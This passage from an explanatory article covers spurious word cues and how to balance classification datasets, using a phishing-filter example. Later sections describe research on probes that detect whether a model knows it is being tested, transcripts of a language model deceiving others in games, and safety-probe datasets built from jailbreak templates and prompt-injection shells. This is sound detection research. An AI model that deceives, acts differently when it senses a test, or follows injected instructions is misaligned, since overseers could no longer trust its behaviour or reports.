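$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

For urgency, $n$ is 51, $\hat p$ is 0.843 and $p_0$ is 0.5, which gives a $z$ of 4.9. Chance alone would produce a $z$ that high about once in two million tries.

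When the vocabulary is large, however, some words will probably pass the test by chance. The researchers applied the test to SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Because they were testing 28,000 words, they divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which raises the threshold to a $z$ of about 4.96. Very many words still exceeded it, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "there". Urgency would narrowly miss this threshold as one of 28,000 words, but as one of six annotated cues it would only need a $z$ of about 2.9.

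The result depends on both how common and how skewed a word is. With two labels, a word that always accompanies the same one has a $z$ of $\sqrt{n}$, so it needs 25 occurrences to reach the threshold of 4.96. A word that accompanies one label 51% of the time needs about 61,500. A larger dataset will therefore have more words over the threshold even if its writers are no more biased, and a word may fall under the threshold only because it is rare. Rare words can still matter, since Eshuijs and colleagues, in the film-review experiment described earlier, found a significant effect from names that occurred only about 25 times each.

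Models pick up the words that the test identifies. Gardner and colleagues gave a language model trained on SNLI single words as its entire input. For the 50 words most strongly associated with a label, the model's average probability for that label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher than for the 50 least associated words. They concede that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect could differ in size in whole sentences.

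### Balancing cues one at a time is too weak

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept the argument about "amazing" and point out that it applies equally to phrases. They illustrate this with a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word carries information about the label, but each two-word phrase determines it. A model could score 100% by learning what the words mean and how "not" reverses them, or by memorising the four phrases. If it memorised them, it would call "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good", and it would have to guess at "good" alone.

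The same thing can happen in the set of 400 e-mails. Suppose all 100 urgent phishing e-mails come from outside the company and all 100 calm ones from inside, while the reverse is true of legitimate e-mails. Urgency is still balanced, and so is the sender's location, because each value of each cue occurs in 100 phishing and 100 legitimate e-mails. Each cue alone carries zero bits about the label, but together they carry 1 bit, so a model that uses both can classify every e-mail correctly without considering what the e-mail asks for.

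Balancing single words can also make phrases more predictive than they were. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, gave each training example a weight and chose the weights so that thousands of words would become less predictive at once. This worked on three of the four datasets they tried. They then took 200 random two-word phrases from each of the three and measured how far the labels of examples containing a phrase departed, on average, from the labels of the dataset as a whole:

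| | Words: before | Words: after | Phrases: before | Phrases: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

For words, the figures are the average departure from equal shares for each label. The phrases became more predictive in all three datasets, and in SNLI the departure doubled. Language models fine-tuned on the reweighted SNLI and QQP still did better on examples where a word had its usual label than where it did not. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the phrases brought the word-level bias back, but they also offer a simpler explanation, that giving a few unusual examples more weight doesn't make them more varied, so the model still has little to generalise from. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation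 is right, and it is clearer evidence of a weakness in reweighting than of one in writing new examples.

### Balancing every combination is too strong

If phrases can give the label away, a designer might go on to balance pairs of words, then triples, and so on. Schwartz and Stanovsky show where this ends with XOR, the rule that depends on whether two inputs differ. Its four examples are already balanced for each input separately. To balance the pairs as well, every pair must also appear with the opposite label:

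| Inputs | Original label | Label of the added example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the addition, each input pair appears once with each label, and no model can do better than guessing. The result holds for texts of any length. If the longest document in a dataset has $n$ features, balancing every combination of up to $n$ features removes all information about the label.

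The added examples are mislabeled, since the exclusive-or of 0 and 0 is 0, not 1. In the e-mail case, balancing every combination would require a copy of each phishing e-mail, with the same sender and request, labeled "legitimate". No designer would write such a dataset on purpose, and Schwartz and Stanovsky are more concerned about automatic filters, which delete the examples that an existing model finds easy. A stronger model detects subtler regularities, so a filter that uses it deletes more examples. They argue that filtering with a sufficiently capable model would leave only examples without any usable pattern. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes all the shortcuts and keeps the rule.

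For phishing, the number of features in a combination doesn't determine whether it should be balanced. Winokur and colleagues give the example of an IT sender who asks for payroll information. IT staff and the payroll office both write plenty of legitimate e-mails, but the combination is suspicious. A designer could reasonably balance the sender's role and the type of request separately and leave the pair predictive. In the made-up set, however, urgency and the sender's location should be balanced jointly so that the pair doesn't predict the label. The two cases can't be told apart by measuring information, because in both pairs each feature could carry zero bits about the label separately and the two could carry 1 bit together.

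### Why someone has to choose

The difference between these two pairs lies in what the designers want the filter to judge, which the counts do not record. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove a version of this point. They construct a pool of data with two features, one of which agrees with the label in 75% of examples and the other in 85%. Two different processes could have produced the pool:

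- The first feature determines the label, apart from random errors in 25% of cases. The second merely follows the label, 80% of the time in one source of data and 90% in another.
- The second feature determines the label, apart from random errors in 15% of cases. The first merely follows the label, 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

When the two sources are the same size, both processes give the same frequency for every combination of features and label, so you can't tell from the pool which feature belongs to the rule. Lin and colleagues prove that any such pool could also have come from a process whose rule uses a different feature.

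They also tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits. In one dataset the shape determined the label, and in the other the colour did. EIIL, a method that tries to infer the separate sources from the pooled data, reached 67% accuracy on new data in the first case and 18% in the second, because its assumptions happened to favour shape. A method that was given the true source of every image reached 66% and 85%. Knowing the sources helps because the method can look for a feature whose relation to the label is the same in every source.

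That method still depends on someone deciding that stability matters and choosing which sources to compare. In their completed review of 287 papers, Bell and Wang found that 126 objected to correlations for failing to generalise, but that researchers rarely specified which data a correlation should generalise to. Only 12 papers used a causal definition.

A causal definition lets a designer choose more directly. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes two properties that Gardner and colleagues' proposal conflates. A feature is informative if it is statistically dependent on the label. The label is invariant to a feature if changing only that feature would not change the label. Eisenstein uses a small grammar for restaurant reviews to show that neither property determines the other.

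Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, and 75% of pizza reviews are positive. The word "pizza" is then informative about the label, but replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" doesn't make the review negative, so the label is invariant to the dish. Now suppose reviewers use negation in half of the positive reviews ("wasn't disappointing") and half of the negative ones ("wasn't delicious"). Neither the negation nor the adjective is informative by itself, for the same reason as in the four-phrase set, but changing either one reverses the sentiment.

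Eisenstein also shows that every part of a sentence can be uninformative only under special conditions. In his grammar, the dish must be unrelated to sentiment, and negation must occur in exactly half of the reviews of each kind. A richer grammar adds more conditions, so in real language nearly every word will be somewhat informative. He recommends that designers concentrate on features that are informative even though changing them would not change the label. Designers need knowledge of the task to identify these features, because they have to judge what the label would be if a feature changed.

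Urgency fits both parts of that description. It carries 0.23 bits of information about the label in NEST-Phish, and changing the tone alone does not change the label. An improper request is also informative, but replacing it with a proper one can change the label, so a designer should leave that correlation in. Eisenstein's criterion is less helpful for negation, which is informative in many datasets and also affects the label. He notes that neither property explains why a designer would balance "not" but leave "delicious" alone.

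In reply to Gardner and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues distinguish irrelevant features, such as a director's name, from necessary ones, such as "not". Their experiments suggest that balance affects the two differently. They trained a model only on sentence pairs that shared most of their words, with every label equally common, and tested it on pairs that shared few. It did poorly, especially on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, although word overlap had carried no information about the label in training. When they ran the same kind of experiment with an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks at the end of a sentence, accuracy barely varied. The amount of overlap changes what a model has to understand, from near-synonyms when the sentences share most of their words to knowledge of the world when they share few. When a cue has zero mutual information with the label,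 a model gains nothing by using it as a shortcut, but examples with and without the cue can still differ in difficulty.

### Correlations as default knowledge

Schwartz and Stanovsky's second objection is that balancing would keep a model from learning the defaults people use to understand text, even if a designer could find the right amount of balancing. Writers leave out most of what their readers need, and readers fill the gaps with these defaults. When asked who the president of the United States is, people assume that the question is about the present and about the real country, not a television series. They also assume that someone who receives a gift is pleased. Each default is a correlation with exceptions, and a dataset that balanced it against those exceptions would no longer contain the correlation.

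They concede that defaults can mislead, as when people take Istanbul for the capital of Turkey because big cities are often capitals. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they want models to unlearn. They also accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve generalisation. When the context is insufficient, they would often prefer a model to abstain or ask for more information. One of their own examples supports this preference. A sentiment classifier was 99.99% confident that a review was positive, although the reviewer had said only that, "to my great surprise", the film differed from expectations. A model that abstained here would not need the default, so their preferred remedy weakens the case for keeping the correlation.

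Eisenstein argues that word meanings are fairly stable, while how often people combine particular words changes from one setting to another. This suggests that the positive meaning of "delicious" is a safer default than the popularity of pizza. A designer can protect cues based on meaning and balance those based on frequency, though facts such as who is president fall somewhere in between.

Urgency has some value as a default, but how much depends on the mail. If phishing and legitimate messages were urgent as often as they are in NEST-Phish, but only 1% of the messages in an inbox were phishing, an urgent message would have about a 6% chance of being phishing, compared with 84% in the dataset. In Hamid and colleagues' collection, the default would be almost useless. A designer who balances urgency in training can still measure those rates in the mail the filter will handle and adjust the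 filter's scores afterwards. If the filter learned the correlation from its training data, there is no separate adjustment to correct.

### Measuring spuriousness

Mutual information measures how much a cue reveals about the label, but not whether the intended features already reveal the same thing. Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, try to separate the two. Partial information decomposition divides what two sets of features jointly reveal about a label into four parts. If $B$ stands for the surface cues and $F$ for the intended features,

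$$I(Y;B,F) = \mathrm{Uni}(Y{:}B|F) + \mathrm{Uni}(Y{:}F|B) + \mathrm{Red}(Y{:}B,F) + \mathrm{Syn}(Y{:}B,F)$$

Each of the two unique parts is available from only one set of features, the redundant part from either set, and the synergistic part only from both together, as in XOR. In the made-up dataset where urgency and the sender's location jointly determined the label, the whole bit of information about the label was synergistic.

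Halder and colleagues propose the unique information in the cues, $\mathrm{Uni}(Y{:}B|F)$, as the measure of spuriousness. To define it, they consider every joint distribution that keeps the relation between cues and label and the relation between intended features and label as they are in the data. They then take the smallest amount of information that $B$ adds to $F$ under any of these distributions:

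$$\mathrm{Uni}(Y{:}B|F) = \min_{Q} I_Q(Y;B \mid F)$$

Spuriousness is zero whenever the cues carry no information about the label, as in a dataset balanced for all its cues jointly. It is also zero when some random scrambling of the intended features would be exactly as informative about the label as the cues.

They estimated the four parts for Waterbirds, with the background as the cue and the bird as the intended feature. Balancing the dataset reduced the background's estimated unique information from 0.167 to 0.0001 bits, and accuracy in the worst cell rose from 30% to 87%. Both changes were in the expected direction, but other results make the measure hard to trust. In the balanced dataset the label has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a clear view of the bird should resolve nearly all of it, yet the bird's unique and redundant information together were estimated at 0.012 bits. The estimator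 first compresses each image into one of a few clusters, which apparently loses most of what distinguishes the birds. In another dataset, which pairs pictures of cars and trucks with handwritten digits, the estimate of the digits' unique information was still 0.246 bits after balancing, although the true value should be zero if the digit carries no information about the vehicle.

A better estimator would expose a problem with the definition. If the intended features determine the label perfectly, a cue can add no further information about the label, so $\mathrm{Uni}(Y{:}B|F)$ is zero however strongly the two are correlated. Puli and colleagues showed that models can still learn a shortcut in that situation. The measure describes what an ideal observer would gain from the cue, but what a model learns also depends on which feature is easier to use. Plain mutual information between the cue and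 the label would still detect the imbalance.

Researchers also disagree about how to define unique information. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) compares several definitions on an example in which each of two sources seems to contribute something of its own. Under the definition that Halder and colleagues use, neither source has any unique information, while under some others, everything each source reveals is unique. All of these definitions also require a designer to first divide the features into $B$ and $F$, which Halder and colleagues acknowledge is not always straightforward.

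## How is a balanced dataset built?

Designers can build a balanced dataset in six steps:

1. Write down the intended rule, precisely enough that two people who apply it would agree on the label.
2. List the surface cues that a model might use in its place.
3. Cross the cues with the label to find the cells.
4. Fill every cell, by writing, collecting or discarding examples.
5. Match the classes in length and format.
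6. Keep near-copies on the same side of the split between training and test data.

Suppose a filter sees each payment request together with the company's record of the supplier. The intended rule is that a request is legitimate if the money would go to the account on record. For a supplier called Hartwell, the record lists an account ending in 4471. A designer can then write four e-mails:

| | Legitimate | Phishing |
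|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Pay Hartwell's invoice before 5 p.m. today. Use the account ending 4471. | Pay Hartwell's invoice before 5 p.m. today. Use the account ending 9026. |
| Calm | Pay Hartwell's invoice any time this month. Use the account ending 4471. | Pay Hartwell's invoice any time this month. Use the account ending 9026. |

Each row is a minimal pair, because its two e-mails have different labels and differ only in who would receive the money. A hundred such sets of four e-mails, each about a different supplier, would put 100 e-mails in each cell. Account 9026 should be the genuine one in some sets, because otherwise a model could learn to treat the number itself as a sign of fraud. The same pattern works for e-mails about passwords, with the company's real login page in one column and an imitation in the other.

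Minimal pairs also reduce the work of crossing cues. NEST-Phish has five annotated flags besides requests for personal information, and crossing them with the label gives 64 cells for 146 e-mails. Ten yes-or-no cues would give 2,048 cells. In a minimal pair, everything the two e-mails share occurs once with each label, so no feature of the shared text, or combination of such features, can carry information about the label, including ones the designer never thought of. The rule remains learnable because the account and the record together still determine the label. The designer still has to write both calm and urgent pairs, because if every pair were calm, urgency would be balanced but the dataset could not show how a model treats urgent e-mails.

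### Discarding examples

The easiest way to even out the cells is subsampling, which means discarding examples from the larger ones. If all cells must be equal, none can be larger than the smallest original cell. NEST-Phish has only 8 urgent legitimate e-mails, so four equal cells would hold 32 e-mails in total, which means discarding the other 114. If urgency only needed to be equally common in both classes, a designer could keep 106 e-mails: all 77 legitimate ones, the 26 calm phishing ones and 3 of the 43 urgent phishing ones. But three examples are too few to measure how a model handles urgent phishing.

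In *Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models for identifying individual differences*, researchers trained classifiers on brain scans from a task with coloured words and wanted about equally many trials of every combination of word and colour. In one type of session, the rarest combination occurred only once or twice per scanning run, so they kept only one or two trials of each combination. They drew 100 different subsamples to use more of the data. Repeated draws include more examples of the common combinations, but the same few examples of the rarest one appear every time.

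Subsampling reduces accuracy less when a dataset is large and repetitive. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) cut SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset described earlier, from 550,000 training examples to 92,000 chosen at random. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, fell only from 92.6% to 88.3%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, keeping a random 40% of the data lowered the best classifier's accuracy from 84.4% to 78.8%.

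### Adding the missing examples

Designers can instead collect more examples for the small cells, which keeps the existing data but takes more labour. An early large project did this for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about photographs. Models could often answer questions in the original VQA dataset correctly without using the photograph. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%, because the people who wrote the questions could see the photograph and tended to ask about things in it.

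*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) introduced a second version, VQA 2.0, in which the same question has different answers for different photographs. Otherwise, even if all answers were equally common across the dataset, a model could still connect each type of question with its usual answer. In the first version, for example, "yes" was right for 98% of questions that began with "Is there a clock". To build the new version, the researchers showed workers a question, its answer and the 24 photographs most similar to the original one. The workers picked a photograph for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question about the new photograph, and their most common answer became its label.

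The dataset nearly doubled, to about 1.1 million pairs of questions and images, but it was still not fully balanced. For 22% of the questions, workers could not find a suitable photograph, often because the object was too small or the alternative was too rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the new answer was the same as the old one.

Goyal and colleagues tested models trained on the original data. A model given only the question scored 48.2% on the original version and 41.4% on the balanced one. The best model that was also given the photograph fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. A model that doesn't use the photograph must get at least one image in each complete pair wrong, so it can score at most about 50% on those pairs. The question-only model's 41.4% is not far below that limit, probably because many questions have only two plausible answers, "yes" and "no".

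In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) could produce most of their missing examples almost mechanically. They studied a test in which each question gives a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, called warrants, and the model has to choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. The language model BERT reached 77% in its best run, three points below the average for untrained people. But in 64% of the questions, "not" appeared in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant was right 61% of the time. Other words also helped predict the right answer.

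The test could be balanced because its creators had written every wrong warrant to support the opposite of the claim. For example, the fact that people can choose not to use Google supports the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly if other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the opposite claim if they all do. Niven and Kao copied each question, negated the claim in the copy and switched the right answer. Each warrant was then right once and wrong once, so its wording alone carried no information about the label. When they trained BERT on the original questions and tested it on the expanded set, it scored 53% in its best run and averaged 50%, the same as guessing.

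The fall to chance is strong evidence that BERT had learned to judge the warrants by their wording. But negating the claims did not remove every cue. When Niven and Kao also trained models on negated copies, the models did better than chance, which the researchers attribute to patterns involving the claim and the warrant together. The Google example may contain such a pattern, since the right warrant includes "not" exactly when the claim does. If many arguments are like this, a model can ignore the argument and compare the two sentences for "not", which would be another exclusive-or cue.

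### When the deciding words are the cue

Minimal pairs have a similar weakness, because the words that decide the label necessarily differ. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) collected pairs modelled on a well-known puzzle: "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large." "It" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", it refers to the suitcase. Crowd workers earned $0.40 for each pair they wrote. Each sentence had to be 15 to 30 words long and share at least 70% of its words with the other. Each pair also had to include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article, which made the topics much more varied. Three other workers, paid $0.03 each, checked each question, and 68% of the 77,000 questions passed. These payments come to about 42 cents per usable question.

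Some of these pairs were still easier than they should have been. In one pair, a monkey plays with balls but ignores blocks because it finds "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. A model can work out what "them" refers to by matching the pleasant word with the object that the monkey plays with. Sakaguchi and colleagues treat this as a bias because the same trick works on many pairs, though it is also close to how a person would reason. Counting words would not reveal the bias because it lies in how the words relate to one another.

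### Adversarial filtering

Sakaguchi and colleagues developed a method called AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) to remove such patterns without having to name them. It deletes the examples that simple classifiers find easy:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the data, discard that part, and use the model to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random sample of 10,000 examples, and have each one predict the labels of the rest.
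3. Score each example by the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the 500 examples with the highest scores, as long as the scores are at least 0.75.
5. Repeat until fewer than 500 examples qualify or the dataset becomes too small.

Filtering reduced WinoGrande from 43,972 questions to 12,282, and about a third of the remaining questions no longer had a partner. Filtering can therefore undo the main benefit of minimal pairs, because the text of a question without a partner occurs with only one label.

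AFLite may also delete examples that a model can classify easily without a shortcut. Le Bras and colleagues used it to reduce SNLI to 92,000 training examples. RoBERTa scored 62.6% on the filtered version, compared with 88.3% after a random cut to the same size. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and the researchers acknowledge that AFLite might have removed such examples. In a phishing dataset, these might include a stranger's blunt request for a password, which a phishing filter should recognise by the intended rule.

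Filtering had mixed effects on what models learned. Le Bras and colleagues also made a less heavily filtered version of SNLI, with 182,000 examples, and tested RoBERTa on pairs of sentences that share many words but where the second doesn't follow from the first. On one type of pair, accuracy was 28.2% after training on the full set, 46.3% after training on the filtered set and 19.6% after training on a random sample of the same size. For images, filtering did not make up for the lost data. On a collection of unusually difficult photographs, a classifier scored 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet, 10.4% after training on a filtered 40% and 8.5% after training on a random 40%.

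Which examples a filter removes as easy depends on the model it uses. After Le Bras and colleagues used an older model to filter SNLI, RoBERTa still scored 78.9% on the remaining examples. Schwartz and Stanovsky note that the best score on WinoGrande was 79% when the dataset came out and later rose to 90%. Filtering makes a dataset hard for the models of its time, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining examples require the intended rule.

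### Matching length, format and authorship

In the Hartwell pairs, the two e-mails have the same length and layout. When the classes come from different sources, designers have to match length and layout separately. *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) gives an example from detectors meant to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's. When the researchers' prompts to ChatGPT didn't specify a length, the resulting detector tended to classify short texts as human. The difference in length between the ChatGPT and human texts was much smaller when the prompts asked for 50, 100 or 200 words.

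If the texts already exist, a designer can use histogram matching. This means sorting the examples into ranges of length and keeping equally many from each class in every range. With 100 phishing and 100 legitimate e-mails, the result might be:

| Length in words | Phishing | Legitimate | Kept from each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 to 200 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Over 200 | 10 | 40 | 10 |

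The designer keeps 120 of the 200 e-mails. Narrower ranges match the lengths more closely but usually waste more examples.

Matching lengths does not remove other differences in format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes that are supposed to detect whether a language model is being tested or serving a real user. The researchers used histogram matching to align the lengths of test questions and casual user requests. Probes could still separate the two with nearly 100% accuracy, because the test questions looked like a benchmark and the requests did not. The researchers then added the two missing combinations, casually worded test questions and benchmark-style user requests, and removed giveaways such as "Answer:" fields. Format no longer predicted the label in the combined data.

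Authorship can also be a cue. *Telling FIBS* (2026) presents 163,016 transcripts, each labeled for whether it contains a knowing falsehood. Some come from games in which a language model deceives others in its own words. The researchers supplemented these games with transcripts that the model had not generated, so that a probe could not use authorship as a shortcut. They also balanced the labels exactly, controlled for length and number of messages, and capped each family of examples at 8,000 transcripts. A phishing dataset needs similar care if a language model writes the fraudulent e-mails and employees write the legitimate ones.

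The last step is to keep related examples in the same set, either training or test. Suppose the urgent request to pay account 4471 is in the training set and the calm one is in the test set. A model could classify the test e-mail correctly by memorizing that Hartwell and 4471 went with "legitimate", without comparing the account with the record. If a minimal pair is split instead, memorization pushes the model toward the wrong answer, because it was trained on nearly the same e-mail with the opposite label. Either split distorts the test score, so all four e-mails belong in the same set, preferably with everything else about that supplier.

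### Six datasets of minimal pairs

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, used minimal pairs on a much larger scale. They wanted to predict how well a probe can detect false or harmful content from the size of the language model and the number of labels. Many public safety datasets were unsuitable because the words alone gave away the label, so probes did well after very few examples. Wu and Wei built six datasets, each with at least a million training examples and 36,000 test examples:

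| Dataset | What both examples share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The subject and the sentence around the answer | The answer, which is true or false |
| Sycophancy | The way a user makes a claim, and the assistant's agreement | Whether the claim is true |
| Policy violation | A request, usually with a model's response | The policy clause to check it against |
| General harm | Much of the wording of a request | The words that make the request harmful or harmless |
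| Jailbreak | A wrapper that pushes a model to comply, and a refusal | The request inside the wrapper |
| Prompt injection | A document, e-mail or tool output, and a refusal | The instruction hidden inside it |

For the truth dataset, Wu and Wei took facts from the public database Wikidata and wrote one sentence template for each of 37 relations, such as place of birth or military branch. Every false answer is the true answer for someone else in the data. For example, Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, so "United States Marine Corps" is false for him but true for another person. A probe therefore cannot simply learn that certain answers are false. Wu and Wei also dropped facts in which the subject and the answer shared a word, and they kept all statements about the same relation on one side of the split.

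A cue still remained in the spelling of names. One pair gives Genichi Kawakami's first name as "Gen'ichi" in the true version and "Angelo" in the false one. Both versions have the same subject, but only "Gen'ichi" resembles the subject's name. A classifier that read one statement at a time reached an AUC of 0.85 on test statements about given names. Wu and Wei left these statements in the test set.

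The sycophancy dataset turns the same facts into conversations in which the assistant agrees with a user's claim in identical words, whether or not the claim is true. Wu and Wei kept only the 71,708 pairs that a small language model judged correctly, because agreeing with a false claim out of ignorance is not sycophancy. In the policy dataset, the same content appears with a clause it violates and with one it does not, so a probe that only recognises harmful content can't distinguish the two cases.

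If only harmful requests came inside jailbreak prompts, a probe could learn to recognise the prompts rather than the harm. To prevent this, Wu and Wei put both requests of a pair into the same wrapper. They used 257 public jailbreak templates and four encodings, such as replacing letters with digits. For prompt injection, they used 65 shells, including e-mail bodies and web pages. Every example ends with the same refusal, because refusing only the harmful requests would reveal the label. In a phishing dataset, the equivalent is to give both e-mails of a pair the same greeting, signature and legal notice.

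### Moving words to the other side

The general harm dataset was harder to balance because its pairs do not come from a fixed template. The language model Claude rewrote harmful requests from 31 public sources as a real person might type them, then wrote a harmless version of each that kept as many of its words as possible. In one pair, the harmful request is about printing "twenty pound" notes at home and the harmless one is about printing "stage money". Half of the pairs differ by seven words or more, so a writer's habits can easily become cues.

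Wu and Wei tracked these habits with a program that counted, for each word except common function words, the pairs in which it appeared only in the harmful request and those in which it appeared only in the harmless one. When the difference reached 30 pairs, the program listed the word for use in later pairs, in the type of request where it had appeared less often. The program updated the list every minute. Using a word in both requests also neutralises it. In one pair, a worker has a debt she "can never pay off", and the requests ask how to hold her to it and how to help her out of it.

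The ledger did not keep the words balanced. By the end of the writing, 13,896 more pairs had "never" only on the harmful side than only on the harmless side. For "own", the harmless side had 14,815 more such pairs. Wu and Wei then edited about half of the one-sided pairs for the six most unbalanced groups of words, which reduced the difference to 7,377 pairs for "never" and 5,988 for "own".

The remaining imbalance is small for any one word. In a set of 522,671 pairs, a rule that labeled a request harmful whenever it contained "never" would be correct about 50.7% of the time. But small imbalances across many words can add up, and even rare cues can matter, as Eshuijs and colleagues found.

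Some of the other checks tied certain words more closely to one label. Wu and Wei rejected any pair with a word such as "fake" or "illegal" in the harmful request, so that harmful requests would not be obvious from their wording. They also rejected pairs with phrases such as "without getting caught" in the harmless request. "Fake" could therefore appear only in harmless requests, and "without getting caught" only in harmful ones. A final check of the labels flagged 5.26% of the pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear, but Wu and Wei kept these pairs as well.

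### How many labels such data require

Wu and Wei define a probe's error as 1 − AUC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. On the truth task, they trained probes that read every layer of a model at every token, using a million labels. The error fell from 0.18 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 for one with 72 billion, both from the Qwen2.5 family. With $N$ as the number of parameters in billions, the results roughly follow

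$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

so each doubling of the model's size lowers the error by about 14%. This is the floor that a probe approaches as the number of labels grows. With $D$ labels, the predicted error is

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}$$

The fraction is the share of the distance from chance to the floor that the probe has not yet covered. The smallest model needed about 8,200 labels to cover half of that distance, and the largest needed about 240. But the 7-billion-parameter model needed more labels (about 2,100) than the 3-billion-parameter model (about 1,000).

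At half the distance, a probe is still far from useful, with an error of about 0.28 for the largest model. A probe on that model needed about 2,900 labels to reach an error of 0.10, and a probe on the 7-billion-parameter model did not reach it with a million. By contrast, on half of the 14 public datasets that Wu and Wei compared, a probe on the 7-billion-parameter model had an error of 0.10 or less after only 32 labels.

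The missing word cues probably explain only part of this gap. Recognising a false statement about Bruce Darnell's military service requires some information about him, and small models store fewer facts. On the sycophancy dataset, which contains only facts that a small model classified correctly, the fitted floor for the largest model is about 0.02. The general harm dataset, which requires less factual knowledge, also needed far fewer labels. The 7-billion-parameter model reached an error of 0.10 on it with about 920 labels.

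The constants vary with the task and the model family, so a designer can't use them to calculate how many e-mails a balanced phishing dataset needs. If phishing were as hard as the truth task, the formula would predict an error of about 0.46 for the 7-billion-parameter model after 146 labels, the number of e-mails in NEST-Phish. The logistic regression on the unbalanced NEST-Phish e-mails had an error of only 0.106.

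## How can a dataset be checked for cues that remain?

Designers may miss some cues when they balance a dataset. A partial-input baseline can help find them. This is a classifier that receives only information that should not suffice for the task, so if it still predicts the label, that information contains a cue. For example, a classifier that read one statement at a time did far better than chance on Wu and Wei's truth dataset, which exposed a remaining cue in the spelling of first names.

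In the Hartwell e-mails, the label depends on whether the account in the e-mail matches the company's record. A designer can train a classifier on the e-mails without the record, and its accuracy should stay near 50%. If it reached 70%, the classifier would be predicting the label from the wording, or perhaps from the account numbers, for instance because the person who invented the fraudulent ones favoured high digits.

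Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the shortened training examples.
4. Test it on the shortened test examples.

A classifier trained on complete examples might fail on shortened ones simply because they look unfamiliar, so the test requires a new classifier. Reading the examples cannot replace the test. A sentence that contains "nobody" looks fine, and only a count over thousands of examples shows that such sentences usually have the same label.

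### Half of each sentence pair

The best-known early use of these baselines was in natural language inference, the task SNLI was built for. Crowd workers for SNLI read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. Without the caption, nobody should be able to tell which label a sentence was written for.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the words and two-word phrases in the second sentences. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it scored about 53%, compared with 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% on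 SNLI with a neural network and ran the same test on nine other datasets. On six of the ten datasets, their method did better than always giving the most common label. On one of them it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for a model that read both sentences, which was 80.6%.

The cues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a caption, workers often wrote "nobody" or "no", or described someone sleeping. To write a sentence that followed from the caption, they replaced "dog" with "animal" and dropped details, which made these sentences short. For the third label, they often added a purpose, which made the sentences long. Some of these habits probably came from the instructions. The example caption there described two dogs running through a field, and the sample sentences mentioned "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick".

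Gururangan and colleagues also tested three leading models that read both sentences. The best model's accuracy was 93.4% on the examples that the baseline had classified correctly and 72.7% on the rest. The gap suggests that the model relied on the same cues, though the second group may also be harder for other reasons. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such cues across the labels rather than deleting the easy examples, which would not necessarily help. If a designer deleted every contradiction that contained "no", for example, the word would become a sign of the other two labels.

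Having a language model write the sentences does not avoid the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports on two classifiers trained only on the second sentences that people wrote for SNLI. They scored 64% and 72% on SNLI, but 82% and 88% on sentences written by GPT-4. The cues in the crowd workers' sentences were apparently stronger in GPT-4's.

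### Six features of an answer

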